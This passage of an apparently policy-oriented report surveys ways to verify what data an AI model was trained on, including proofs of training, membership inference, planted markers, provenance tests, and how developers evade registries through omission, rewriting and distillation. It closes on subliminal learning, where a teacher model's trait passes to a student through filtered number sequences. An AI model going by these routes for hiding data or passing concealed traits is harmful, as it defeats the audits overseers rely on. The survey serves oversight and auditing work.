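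Fine-tuning takes much less computation to prove. A common method called LoRA trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged, so there is less to prove at each step. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls this kind of fine-tuning the natural starting point. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports proving times of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step. At that rate, proving a run of 1,000 steps would take about five to nine hours. That seems practical for the small datasets that can change a model's behaviour most, but this kind of proof would not work for ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all the parameters.

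### A proposal for the largest runs

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, cite an earlier estimate that proving a large training run would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training itself. They argue that this cost comes from the current approach, not from zero-knowledge proofs as such, and propose proving a sample of the calculations instead of all of them.

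1. Before training, the developer publishes a single hash that combines the top hash of the dataset, a commitment to the starting parameters and the hash of a private description of the training procedure.
2. The auditor picks random items from the committed dataset. The developer runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the description.
3. During training, the developer's chips hash six intermediate results in every layer of the model at each step. Devices on the network cables hash the traffic between machines, so that the developer can't invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened.
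4. The auditor picks steps to challenge. The developer reruns them and proves that a random sample of the calculations matches the published hashes.

The sampling uses the same formula as replay. If 1% of the numbers in a result were wrong, a check of 4,605 of them would miss the error about once in 10^20 attempts. Unlike most earlier designs, this one keeps the training method secret by showing the auditor only its hash.

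Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated the cost of such proofs for Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters, assuming a training budget of $100 million. Proving one full training step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost about $14,000. They suggest ten such challenges and 10,600 smaller ones, for about $326,000 in all. Making the training run exactly repeatable would cost the developer more than the proofs, because it slows training. The slowdown was 1.6% to 8.2% when they measured it on a model with 7 billion parameters. They expect a total overhead of 2% to 10%.

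Apart from that measurement, most of these figures are estimates. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of a language model's full training step in the arithmetic that GPUs actually use, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call producing one the riskiest part of their plan. The closest result they cite is a proof of one LoRA step on a 13-billion-parameter model, which took about 250 seconds and used simplified arithmetic. In June 2026 they estimated that a working demonstration was about three years away.

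The design covers only the pretraining of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It leaves out mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Several developers now build their largest models this way. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning, which makes up much of the training after pretraining, and runs spread across several data centres.

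The design would detect large undeclared collections of data well but small ones poorly. If a developer trained on α times as much data as it had committed to, Q random checks of the input would expose it with probability 1 − α^(−Q). A 99% chance of detection would take seven checks if the developer had doubled its data, 49 if it had added a tenth, and about 46,000 if it had added 0.01%, such as a small set of pathogen data.

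Faulty hardware complicates every check that depends on exact repetition. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that chips would silently make between 100 and 1,000 errors during a run of this size, and they list distinguishing these errors from fraud as an open problem. An auditor who treated every mismatch as fraud would sometimes reject honest developers, while one who ignored isolated mismatches could miss deliberate cheating.

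The system could also prove claims about what the data contains. A developer could commit to a limit on the share of its data that a public classifier flags as, say, virology, and prove on a random sample that it had kept to the limit, without showing anyone the data. Because the check uses a sample, it could show that the share was small but not that it was zero.

### Hardware that vouches for its code

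Some processors have a protected mode, known as a trusted execution environment, that keeps the machine's owner from reading or altering a program while it runs. In a process called attestation, the chip computes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. A verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate to confirm that a genuine chip ran exactly that program.

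Attestation covers the code that ran, so it is evidence about the data only if that code checks the data. Akgül and colleagues observe that secure hardware can't by itself settle a dispute about which data a developer used. The program would have to hash each batch as it read it, compare the result with the committed top hash, stop if they differed, and sign the finished parameters. An auditor would have to read the program to confirm that it did all this. The chip's attestation would then cover the whole run, so nobody would need to replay a sample of it or prove each multiplication.

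This approach requires trusting the chip maker. If a manufacturer leaked its signing keys, or a developer found a physical way into the chip, someone could produce false attestations that look genuine. A national regulator might accept that risk, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think the approach is unsuitable for an international agreement, because governments would have to rely on the handful of companies that make the chips. They expect purpose-built verification chips to take six to ten years, and say that the current protected mode on NVIDIA's GPUs can't yet hash the traffic between chips in the same machine, which their design requires.

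Secure hardware could also make replay more acceptable to developers. Choi and colleagues' verifier sees everything, but a replay program inside a protected environment could read the data and report only whether the step matched. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, makes a related case for using code instead of human inspectors, who remember what they see. Both sides can check in advance that a program will not keep what it reads. The article describes a demonstration in which OpenMined, a non-profit, worked with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic to show how parties can inspect such code together.

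The methods ask a verifier to trust quite different things.

| Method | What she receives | What she has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed checkpoints and memorisation tests | The data, the code and the checkpoints | That nobody has found a new way to forge a log |
| Training Witnesses | The certificate and the finished parameters | The scrambled software on the developer's machines, and the starting model |
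| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | Commitments and a short proof | The cryptography |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' sampled proofs | Commitments, proofs and hashes of network traffic | The cryptography, the network devices and a large enough sample |
| Secure hardware | A signed statement | The chip maker, the chip's resistance to tampering, and her own reading of the code |

### What no proof of training covers

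None of these methods can show that the data came from where the developer says it did. A folder of pirated novels has a valid top hash whatever label the developer gives it. Books3, the pirated collection that circulated under a permissive licence, would have passed every check described here. To test the label, an overseer still needs contracts, crawl logs and sellers' files. A commitment helps with that work because the overseer knows she is sampling the data the developer used.

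Certificates cannot rule out that another run contributed to the model. A certificate for a fine-tuning run starts from an already trained model, and Liu and Sharma make no claim about what went into that model. Certificates for every earlier run, back to the random initial weights, would account for those runs, but they would not reveal distillation. A developer could secretly train one model on data it wanted to hide, have that model write synthetic text, and train a second model on the text with a valid certificate.

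A developer could also certify one model and sell access to another. This is easier to catch because an official can compare the parameters in use with the certificate. For an online service, the official could ask for zero-knowledge proofs that a committed model produced individual answers. Current systems can do this for models of up to 13 billion parameters, although the proofs take minutes.

To find a secret training run, an overseer would have to monitor the computers. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that would tie each computation to the hardware that performed it and the time it ran. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* suggests a cheaper test for data centres meant only to run finished models. The test relies on a property that running models has and large-scale training lacks, so an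 inspector could confirm that no large training run was under way without learning what the machines were doing. Both methods would work only in data centres that the inspector knew about, and a small model for producing synthetic text might be trained without a data centre.

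## Testing a finished model for undeclared data

An overseer may have access only to the finished model, or only to its answers. Without a training log she can't replay the training run or check a proof of it, and without a court order or inspection power she can't search the data. She can still look for traces of the data in the model's behaviour.

### How membership inference works

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token in a text. Its loss on the text is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. A token given a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum, and one given 1% adds 4.6. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a text with an unusually low loss is more likely to be one of them. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) describes the simplest test, which classifies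 every text with a loss below a threshold as training data.

A model can have low loss on a text it never trained on, because some texts are easy to predict. A standard software licence, for example, is easier to predict than an eccentric poem. A better test compares the model with a similar reference model that did not train on the text. If the suspect model predicts the poem much better than the reference model does, training on the poem is a plausible explanation. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), one of the strongest tests, uses many reference models, some trained with the text and some without, and checks which group the suspect model resembles.

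The threshold determines how often the test is wrong. The test's true positive rate is the share of used texts that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of unused texts that it flags. A stricter threshold lowers both. Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random used text above a random unused one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The true positive rate at a very low false positive rate matters more to an overseer than the AUC, because each false flag could become a false accusation.

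Most of these tests need the probability the model assigns to each token, so the overseer must have the model's parameters or an online service that reports those probabilities.

### How well the tests work on language models

Early tests performed poorly. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five tests on the Pythia models, whose training data is public. No test reached an AUC of 0.6 except on computer code from GitHub. They pointed out that developers train on an enormous corpus roughly once, so a single document has little effect on the model. Unused documents also share much of their wording with used ones. On average, 41% of the seven-word sequences in unused biomedical papers appeared in the training data.

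Weak tests might have explained these results, so Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models on web text and ran LiRA on models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). The best AUC was 0.699 with ordinary training and 0.797 for a model that went through the same data ten times. In one experiment, half the texts in the pool were training data. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA flagged most confidently, 713 were training data, compared with about 500 expected from picking at random.

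Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the most carefully controlled experiment, in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a late training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, using the developer's data in its original order. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into that data. The developer's released model was trained on the same data without the insertions, so it was close to an ideal reference model.

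Inserting a document once had an effect like raising the probability of a token from 20% to about 20.4%. This effect was unmistakable across thousands of pairs, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the test caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents. Adjusting the score for the noise in each document raised that to 8.8%, and setting separate thresholds for each type of text raised it further to 31.4%. These figures overstate how well the test would work for an overseer, who would not have such a good reference model.

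Some documents are much easier to detect than others. With separate thresholds, the basic test caught 52% of short Stack Exchange posts and 5.5% of scientific papers. It caught 79% of papers that Banaei and colleagues inserted eight times, though they measured this on only about 100 pairs. A widely copied novel should therefore be easier to detect than a blog post. Most of the evidence remained after later fine-tuning, with 89% of the average effect still present after the developer's full post-training recipe.

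In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 tests on OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, after matching texts used in training with unused ones for quality, date and vocabulary where they could. The best AUC was 0.68. Collections of maths problems written for training were easier to detect, with an average AUC of 0.86 among the better tests, compared with 0.59 for other data. For one post-training dataset that pairs preferred answers with rejected ones, the average was 0.50, no better than chance. An overseer looking for a small, harmful fine-tuning set might therefore find it easily or miss it completely.

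### Why half the flags can be wrong

Suppose a registry holds one million documents and a developer secretly trained on 10,000 of them. An overseer runs a test that flags 10% of used documents and 0.1% of unused ones. It correctly flags 1,000 documents and wrongly flags 990 of the other 990,000. About half of the 1,990 flags are wrong despite the low false-positive rate, because unused documents far outnumber used ones.

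The test in this example is better than the ones researchers have measured. For the same registry, the table uses the rates that Banaei and colleagues found with one threshold for all documents and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Test | Used documents flagged | Unused documents flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example, catching 10% | 1,000 | 990 | 50% |
| Noise-adjusted score, catching 2.94% | 294 | 990 | 23% |
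| Basic score, catching 0.19% | 19 | 990 | 2% |

The list from the first test would still help an inspector who later got access to the data. She would find about 1,000 of the 1,990 flagged documents there, compared with about 20 if she looked up 1,990 documents chosen at random.

The overseer can also use the total number of flags. She would expect 1,000 if the developer had used none of the documents, so 1,990 suggests that it used many. But she has to be sure of the false positive rate. If it were 0.2%, she would expect 2,000 flags from a developer that had used none of them.

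Another approach, proposed in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025), is to limit the share of wrong flags in the list, but this makes the list much shorter. Banaei and colleagues applied such a limit, set at 5%, with their noise-adjusted score and a single threshold. When half the documents in the pool had been used in training, they could name about 54 of 4,832. They could name essentially none when the share was 5% or less, and in the registry example it is only 1%.

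### Testing a whole collection

Combining the scores of many documents works much better. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024), Puerto, Gubri and colleagues had argued that the tests work on language models only when scores are combined. Banaei and colleagues found that 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that a model had trained on a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. They needed 14 pairs with a reference model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with an earlier published version of the model, which an outsider could get more easily. Most registered datasets have far more documents than that.

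The comparison texts must be very similar to the collection under test. In the same experiment, training on some scientific papers also made papers that nobody had inserted easier for the model to predict, and this effect was nearly twice as large as that of inserting a paper. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unused papers with unused Stack Exchange posts, and more than 99.9% of the time the test falsely indicated that the model had trained on the papers. Testing more documents does not correct this kind of error.

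An overseer who suspected that a developer had used a restricted virology dataset would need, for comparison, similar virology texts that the developer had certainly not used. A registry could provide them if data owners deposited a random part of each dataset and never released that part. Chinese registration agencies already receive a sample with each application, but the sample comes from the data being registered, so a developer may have trained on it.

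Even a correct result may not identify the exact file. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) finds that standard tests do not reliably distinguish training on a record from training on similar ones, and concludes that a positive score cannot prove an individual copyright or licensing claim. This is a serious problem for a user who wants to know whether a company trained on her chats, but it matters less for pathogen data, where a near copy could be just as dangerous.

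### Why a score is not proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* *On Your Data*, go further and argue that no such test, including future ones, can prove that a commercial model trained on an ordinary text. The argument has four premises:

1. To accuse a developer convincingly, a data owner must show that the model's behaviour would be very unlikely if the developer had left the text out. The test therefore needs a false positive rate that is known to be low.
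2. That rate depends on how models behave when they are trained without the text and with everything else unchanged.
3. Outsiders can't produce such models. They don't know the rest of the data or the training method, and retraining a large model costs too much.
4. The available substitutes do not measure the same rate.

The fourth premise needs the most support, and Zhang and colleagues examine three substitutes. The first is to measure false positives on texts published after the developer stopped collecting data. Those texts mention later events, so the model may predict them less accurately for reasons other than their absence from the training data.

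The second is to compare texts from just before and just after that date. This covers only a narrow period. The developer may also have collected a particular source much earlier, in which case there would be nothing to find.

The third is to compare a published text with unpublished alternatives, such as drafts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose Harry Potter's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the novels would still predict the published version better, because it would have trained on reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia entries about Harry Potter.

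The argument holds for an outsider who wants to prove a case against a secretive developer. Banaei and colleagues could measure their error rates only because OLMo's developer had published its data and training recipe. A regulator could in principle order a developer to train a model without the disputed text, but one with that power could demand the data instead. An overseer can still use the scores to decide where to look first.

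### Planting a marker in advance

A data owner can avoid the problem by putting something random into the data before releasing it. Suppose a news publisher draws a nine-digit number at random and hides it in the code of an article's web page. Later it measures the model's loss on that number and on 999 other random numbers. If the model never trained on the page, the hidden number has a one in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss. If the publisher counts any of the k lowest losses among N numbers as evidence of training, the false positive rate is at most k/N. The publisher doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the training data.

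Publishing the number must not affect the other texts that the model trains on. Zhang and colleagues think a meaningless string that only crawlers read will usually meet this condition. The number must also be random, and a judge would want evidence that the publisher had not picked it after seeing which numbers the model ranked highest. A registry could provide that evidence by storing the marker, or its fingerprint, with a date. China's registration system already accepts an optional watermark.

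Markers cannot help with data that is already public. A string on one page may leave too faint a trace, but a publisher could put the same string on many pages. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) describes five kinds of marker and reports an AUC above 0.86 even after the whole text has been paraphrased. It estimates how detectable the markers are from earlier research on membership inference, so a direct test on a large model would be more convincing.

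Watermarks spread the marker through the whole text. The owner rewrites the data with a slight preference for words on a secret, randomly chosen list, and a model trained on the rewritten data picks up the preference. Zhang and colleagues give an example of a passage that would contain about nine listed tokens by chance but has 28. The probability of that happening by chance is 7 in 100 trillion.

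A watermark reportedly remains detectable in a trained model when only 5% of the training text carries it. Few publishers could supply 5% of a pretraining corpus, but a vendor could easily supply that much of a fine-tuning set. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) describes a test that needs only a fine-tuned model's answers and gives a strong signal when about half the data carries the watermark. The test works less well for tasks with short or predictable answers.

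### Getting the text back out

Plaintiffs in several copyright cases have offered the model's reproduction of their text as more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues accept this as proof under certain conditions. The chance of a false match is roughly the number of prompts the tester tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. A match proves nothing if the model continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", because there is only one obvious continuation. If a short prompt produces two or three distinctive sentences exactly as a newspaper printed them, coincidence is very unlikely.

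Long works provide the strongest evidence. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. Two 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama had memorised most of several books, and some books in full. Most models had memorised little of the other books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) also counts near-verbatim passages as evidence if they are long enough that memorisation is by far the most plausible explanation.

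Failing to extract a text is very weak evidence that the developer didn't use it. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 training texts that their test had correctly flagged. Even the easiest text to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

A tester who has access only to an online chatbot should make sure that it can't search the web, because it could otherwise copy a page that the model never trained on. Passage length also matters when a work is famous, since many websites quote the opening lines of a well-known novel but few reproduce a whole chapter.

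### Whether one model descends from another

A company may fine-tune someone else's model and present the result as its own. The original model's training data is then part of the new model's history, so any record that lists only the company's own data is incomplete.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found a way to test for this using the order of the training data. Models predict text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on, and some of this pattern survives fine-tuning. The test has three steps:

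1. The original developer takes a random sample of its training texts and notes when the original model trained on each.
2. It obtains the suspect model's probability for each text. If the service does not report probabilities, the developer can estimate them from the model's answers.
3. It checks whether the suspect model predicts the later texts better.

Developers normally shuffle their data, so an unrelated model should show such a pattern only by chance, and the developer can calculate that probability exactly. The random order serves the same purpose as a planted marker, so Zhang and colleagues' objection does not apply.

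Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models. For all but six, the probability of seeing by chance a pattern at least as strong as the one observed was at most one in 100 million. The pattern was weak, so the test needed about 100,000 tokens of text for Pythia models and five million for OLMo models.

The test also revealed a probable error in the public documentation for one widely used Pythia model. The documentation states that the developers trained the model on data with duplicates removed, but the order of the data strongly indicates that they used the version with duplicates. An overseer could check a developer's claim in the same way if she had the training order of each candidate dataset.

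The main obstacle is that the original developer must know its training order and be willing to use it. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest revealing only part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. A dishonest developer could invent an order that fits a rival's model, so an overseer should prefer an order that the developer committed to in a registry before the dispute.

Other descent tests don't need the training order. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compares the parameters of two models. It detected a link to Llama 2 in a model that had since trained on another 750 billion tokens, and confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, derives from Llama 2. The test works only if the overseer has both sets of parameters.

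*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) checks whether a suspect model's answers match the supposed original's more often than those of unrelated models do. This takes fewer resources, but Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained separately on similar data can resemble each other more than a derivative resembles its original. Matching answers are therefore a reason to investigate but don't prove that one model derives from the other.

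None of this directly settles a complaint about distillation. The models Kuditipudi and colleagues tested were modified copies of an original, not new models trained on its outputs. The researchers also tried to identify a model from text alone. One method needed several hundred thousand tokens. Another needed only a few hundred, but it required retraining the original on the last part of its data. If officials obtained a rival's synthetic data, they could in principle use these methods to test which model wrote it.

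### When to demand the records

The table gives a judgement on each kind of finding. "Proof" here means proof of the stated fact, which may be narrower than the accusation.

| Finding | Enough to demand training records? | Proof without them? |
|---|---|---|
| One document has a high membership score | Only alongside other evidence | No |
| A collection scores higher than closely matched unused texts | Yes | No |
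| A dated random marker ranks first among thousands of alternatives | Yes | Yes, that the model trained on text containing it |
| A dataset's watermark appears in the model's answers | Yes | Yes, that it trained on marked text, if the owner fixed the secret list in advance |
| The model reproduces a long, distinctive passage without web search | Yes | Yes, that it trained on a copy of the passage |
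| A descent test succeeds with a training order committed to in advance | Yes | Yes, that one model derives from the other |
| Two models give similar answers | Usually | No |
| The tests find nothing | Other evidence may be enough | No, this does not clear the developer |

Chinese inspectors and the EU's AI Office can request information without these findings, so the tests mainly help them decide which developer to ask and about which data. The findings matter more where a claimant must produce some evidence first. Under the French bill, a single indication making it plausible that the developer used a work would shift the burden of proof to the developer. A novelist might offer a high membership score for her book, but the registry example suggests such a score could easily be wrong. A court should ask for stronger evidence, such as a long extracted passage or a result for a whole collection.

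In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) find that membership inference tests weaken when a developer rewords its training text. They also point out that the 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* relied on documents and the company's admissions, not on tests of its models. Even if a model had reproduced a whole chapter, the judge would still have needed those documents to learn whether the company had bought the book or downloaded it from a pirate library.

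## How a registry can be evaded, and what gives it away

A developer can evade a registry without forging anything by leaving a dataset out, describing it too vaguely to check, rewriting it until the original is hard to recognise, or training in a country that doesn't require reporting. Most public cases involve pirated books or distillation. Some of the other methods seem to have no public case, and the only evidence for them is that current rules would allow them.

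### Missing and vague entries

A developer can evade a registry by leaving out a source. A lawsuit by authors, not a public record, revealed to outsiders that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries. Traces of an omitted source are usually in the developer's own files, such as download logs, storage bills, invoices and staff messages. These records can outlast the data. OpenAI had deleted its LibGen datasets, but its internal messages about the deletion survived, and a judge demanded them.

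An overseer can look for large omissions by adding up the token counts a record gives for each source. The total should match the amount of distinct text in the training log, and the developer would need to explain a gap of 5%. A few thousand virology papers would be too small a share of the total to show up this way. Catching those would require the developer to commit to its data before the run and let someone replay a sample of the training steps. Employees who prepared the data also know what was in it, so legal protection for whistleblowers may be the least expensive check.

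A vague entry defeats checks of both coverage and accuracy, because nobody can show that it is wrong. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, cite OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which mentions public data such as internet text and data licensed from other companies. They argue that disclosure rules alone do little for an author, because she still has to prove what the developer used.

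Vague entries are easy to spot, but a regulator would find them hard to punish because a statement like "we may use web data" is never false. A registry could require every entry to include a specific claim that could prove false, such as a file count, a date range or a fingerprint. A regulator could then fine a developer that entered a false file count.

### Borrowed proof and borrowed certificates

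False proof of origin makes a registry entry inaccurate. The proof is often a genuine licence that applies to something else, like the permissive licence distributed with Books3, or the many licences on Hugging Face that cover a dataset's code but not its data. A developer who knowingly submits such proof can therefore claim it was a mistake.

An overseer can check for a forged licence or contract by asking the other party. For example, it could pick twenty licensed datasets from a developer's record and ask each licensor whether it granted those rights. China's registration agencies may already contact third parties in this way, but the guidelines don't require it. The method fails when the licensor never had the rights itself, so the overseer also has to ask where the licensor got the data.

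A company can also defeat binding by relying on a certificate for a different version of its dataset. It might register a forum archive with the usernames removed and train on the original archive. Both versions have the same name, period and description, so the certificate appears to fit either. The swap leaves a mismatch in size or content, and a model that reproduced usernames would be a strong hint. The wrong version can also get into a record by accident, as probably happened in the documentation for one of the Pythia models.

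Requiring a fingerprint would close most of this gap. For data that changes daily, the holder could file a dated fingerprint of each version it sells or trains on.

### Data with a cleaner label

Suppose a university collects posts from a hobby forum whose terms allow research. A vendor downloads the university's release, removes the usernames and sells the result. A developer buys it under a valid contract and records it as licensed data, although the forum's members never agreed to commercial use.

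A registry entry can be inaccurate in a way that an inspection of the developer's files alone would miss. China's filing standard helps by requiring developers to review a seller's materials on where the data came from, but the seller can supply a contract that traces the data back only one step.

Evidence of evasion can be found outside the developer. The same posts may appear in two registries under different names, and a registry that stored codes derived from content, as CommonsDB does, could detect the match. A vendor with five employees and no crawler is unlikely to have collected a billion pages. A developer that financed the university's collection would also have trouble claiming that it only bought a finished product.

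A registry could narrow the gap by rejecting any entry for processed data that doesn't cite the entry for its source. It could also ask who paid to collect the data.

### Rewriting

A developer can also process data until it counts as new. Under the Chinese rule on derived data, this can give the developer its own right to register the result. The original data then no longer appears in the record, and the model's behaviour may not reveal it either.

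Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training*, fine-tuned Llama 2 models on either original Wikipedia articles or copies that GPT-4o had rewritten in a lyrical style. They then ran five membership inference tests, using the original articles as the suspect text.

| Test | AUC, trained on originals | AUC, trained on rewrites | Caught at a 5% false positive rate, originals | Caught at a 5% false positive rate, rewrites |
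|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.000 | 0.539 | 100% | 4% |
| Comparison with a reference model | 0.971 | 0.603 | 85% | 10% |
| Loss adjusted for how well the text compresses | 1.000 | 0.521 | 100% | 8% |
| Least likely tokens only | 1.000 | 0.563 | 100% | 4% |
| Recall | 0.999 | 0.558 | 100% | 0% |

Random guessing would catch 5% in the last column. The important result is the fall to near chance. The near-perfect results on the originals are much better than an overseer could expect for pretraining data, probably because fine-tuning on a small set leaves a strong trace.

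Li and colleagues also propose a remedy. The owner needs her own texts, similar texts the developer certainly didn't use, and another language model to do the rewriting.

1. The helper model rewrites the opening sentences of some of her texts in 23 styles, such as lyrics, news and instructions.
2. She measures how confidently the suspect model continues each opening and keeps the five best styles.
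3. The helper rewrites her texts and the comparison texts in each of the five, and she keeps the style in which an ordinary test best separates the two groups.
4. She refines the instructions by comparing the helper's rewrites with the suspect model's own continuations, then runs the test on the final rewrites.

In simulations with Pythia, Llama 2 and Falcon models, this consistently restored the signal. The third step can mislead an overseer, because a search for the style that best separates two groups will find some separation by chance. To avoid this, she could choose the style on half of her texts and run the final test on the other half. A developer that used dozens of styles at once would be harder to catch than those in the simulations.

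Rewriting leaves better evidence on the developer's side. The developer must have held the originals, and rewriting a large corpus takes a lot of computation that someone has to pay for. Developers also rewrite text for innocent reasons, such as to improve its quality, so a ban would make little sense. If they had to keep the originals and the rewriting instructions for as long as they keep the rewritten data, an inspector could compare the original text with the rewritten version.

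### Distillation and the disputes over it

Distillation removes the original sources more thoroughly. A developer can truthfully record that a certain model wrote a dataset, but the entry would not show what that model was trained on. After several generations of models, the original sources may be untraceable. Mukherjee and Chang call this copyright laundering.

One proposal is that once a court finds a model's training unlawful, it should presume that later models derived mainly from its outputs are tainted too. A later developer could rebut this by proving a separate, lawful lineage or by rebuilding the model. This gives developers a reason to record which models generated their training data. However, the presumption applies only after a court's finding, and cases often settle, as the one against Anthropic did. Its proponents also acknowledge the objection that the rule could penalise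 valuable products that copy nothing.

The public disputes concern a different victim, the company whose model wrote the data. According to Just Security, an online policy journal, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface in 2024. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs of distillation. That September, in material *Nature* published with their paper on R1, DeepSeek's researchers denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but said its base model had trained on web pages, some of which contained those models' answers. If so, a developer can unintentionally train on a rival's outputs, and "web pages" would be an accurate registry entry.

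The accusations became more specific in 2026, when Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. None of the companies had replied when TechInformed reported the story.

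OpenAI wrote to the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek kept trying to distil leading models, according to Caixin Global (2026). Google also reported attempts to copy its Gemini model but named no company (The Deep View, *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*). In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes a Chinese industry expert who called distillation a widely used technique, and reports that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the state-run Global Times.

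In July Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, said Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its performance to a new architecture (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). Another member of the team joked that Moonshot deserved a Guinness record, since the two models were released only 15 days apart (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Researchers quoted by the South China Morning Post also pointed to a lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

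The argument about dates addresses only one model. On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models for Kimi K2 and K3. They also accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (CyberScoop, *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*). China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral practice that American companies use too. The agencies published no evidence, according to Chen and Li (2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In July Beijing had said that American companies trained on Chinese models' outputs (The Straits Times, 2026, *China accuses US AI firms of using its data*).

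On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). According to 李, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had conceded in July that distillation could not account for K3's performance. Both statements could be true, because distilled data can improve a model without explaining most of its ability.

Anthropic has fairly good evidence of who sent the questions, but much weaker evidence of what happened to the answers. It comes closest to linking them to a model in the case of MiniMax, where it matched the timing of the requests to the company's public product plans. The accusers hold the account logs and the accused hold the training data, so neither side can establish alone whether the answers were used in training. An overseer with access to both could compare fingerprints of short passages from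 the logs with fingerprints from a committed training set, without showing either company the other's data. This comparison would miss answers that had been rewritten.

Middlemen make training data harder to trace. Anthropic described resellers that mix distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic, including one that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A developer that bought finished question-and-answer sets from such a business could list it as a data vendor and never ask which model wrote the answers. China's data standard requires the generating model's provider and version. A registry could also require developers to report how they got access to the model, how many examples it generated and what instructions it was given.

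A registry would also have to distinguish permitted from unauthorised distillation, and the law offers little help. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global that neither American nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly enough to support a lawsuit. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face signed a letter in July asking policymakers not to confuse ordinary model development with unauthorised extraction. Some companies draw the line themselves. ByteDance's founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*), and ByteDance is not among the companies the US agencies named. An inspector could ask for such a policy and check it against purchase records.

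### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A complete and honest description of a synthetic dataset can still omit what matters most about it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the steps:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as cats.
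2. They ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

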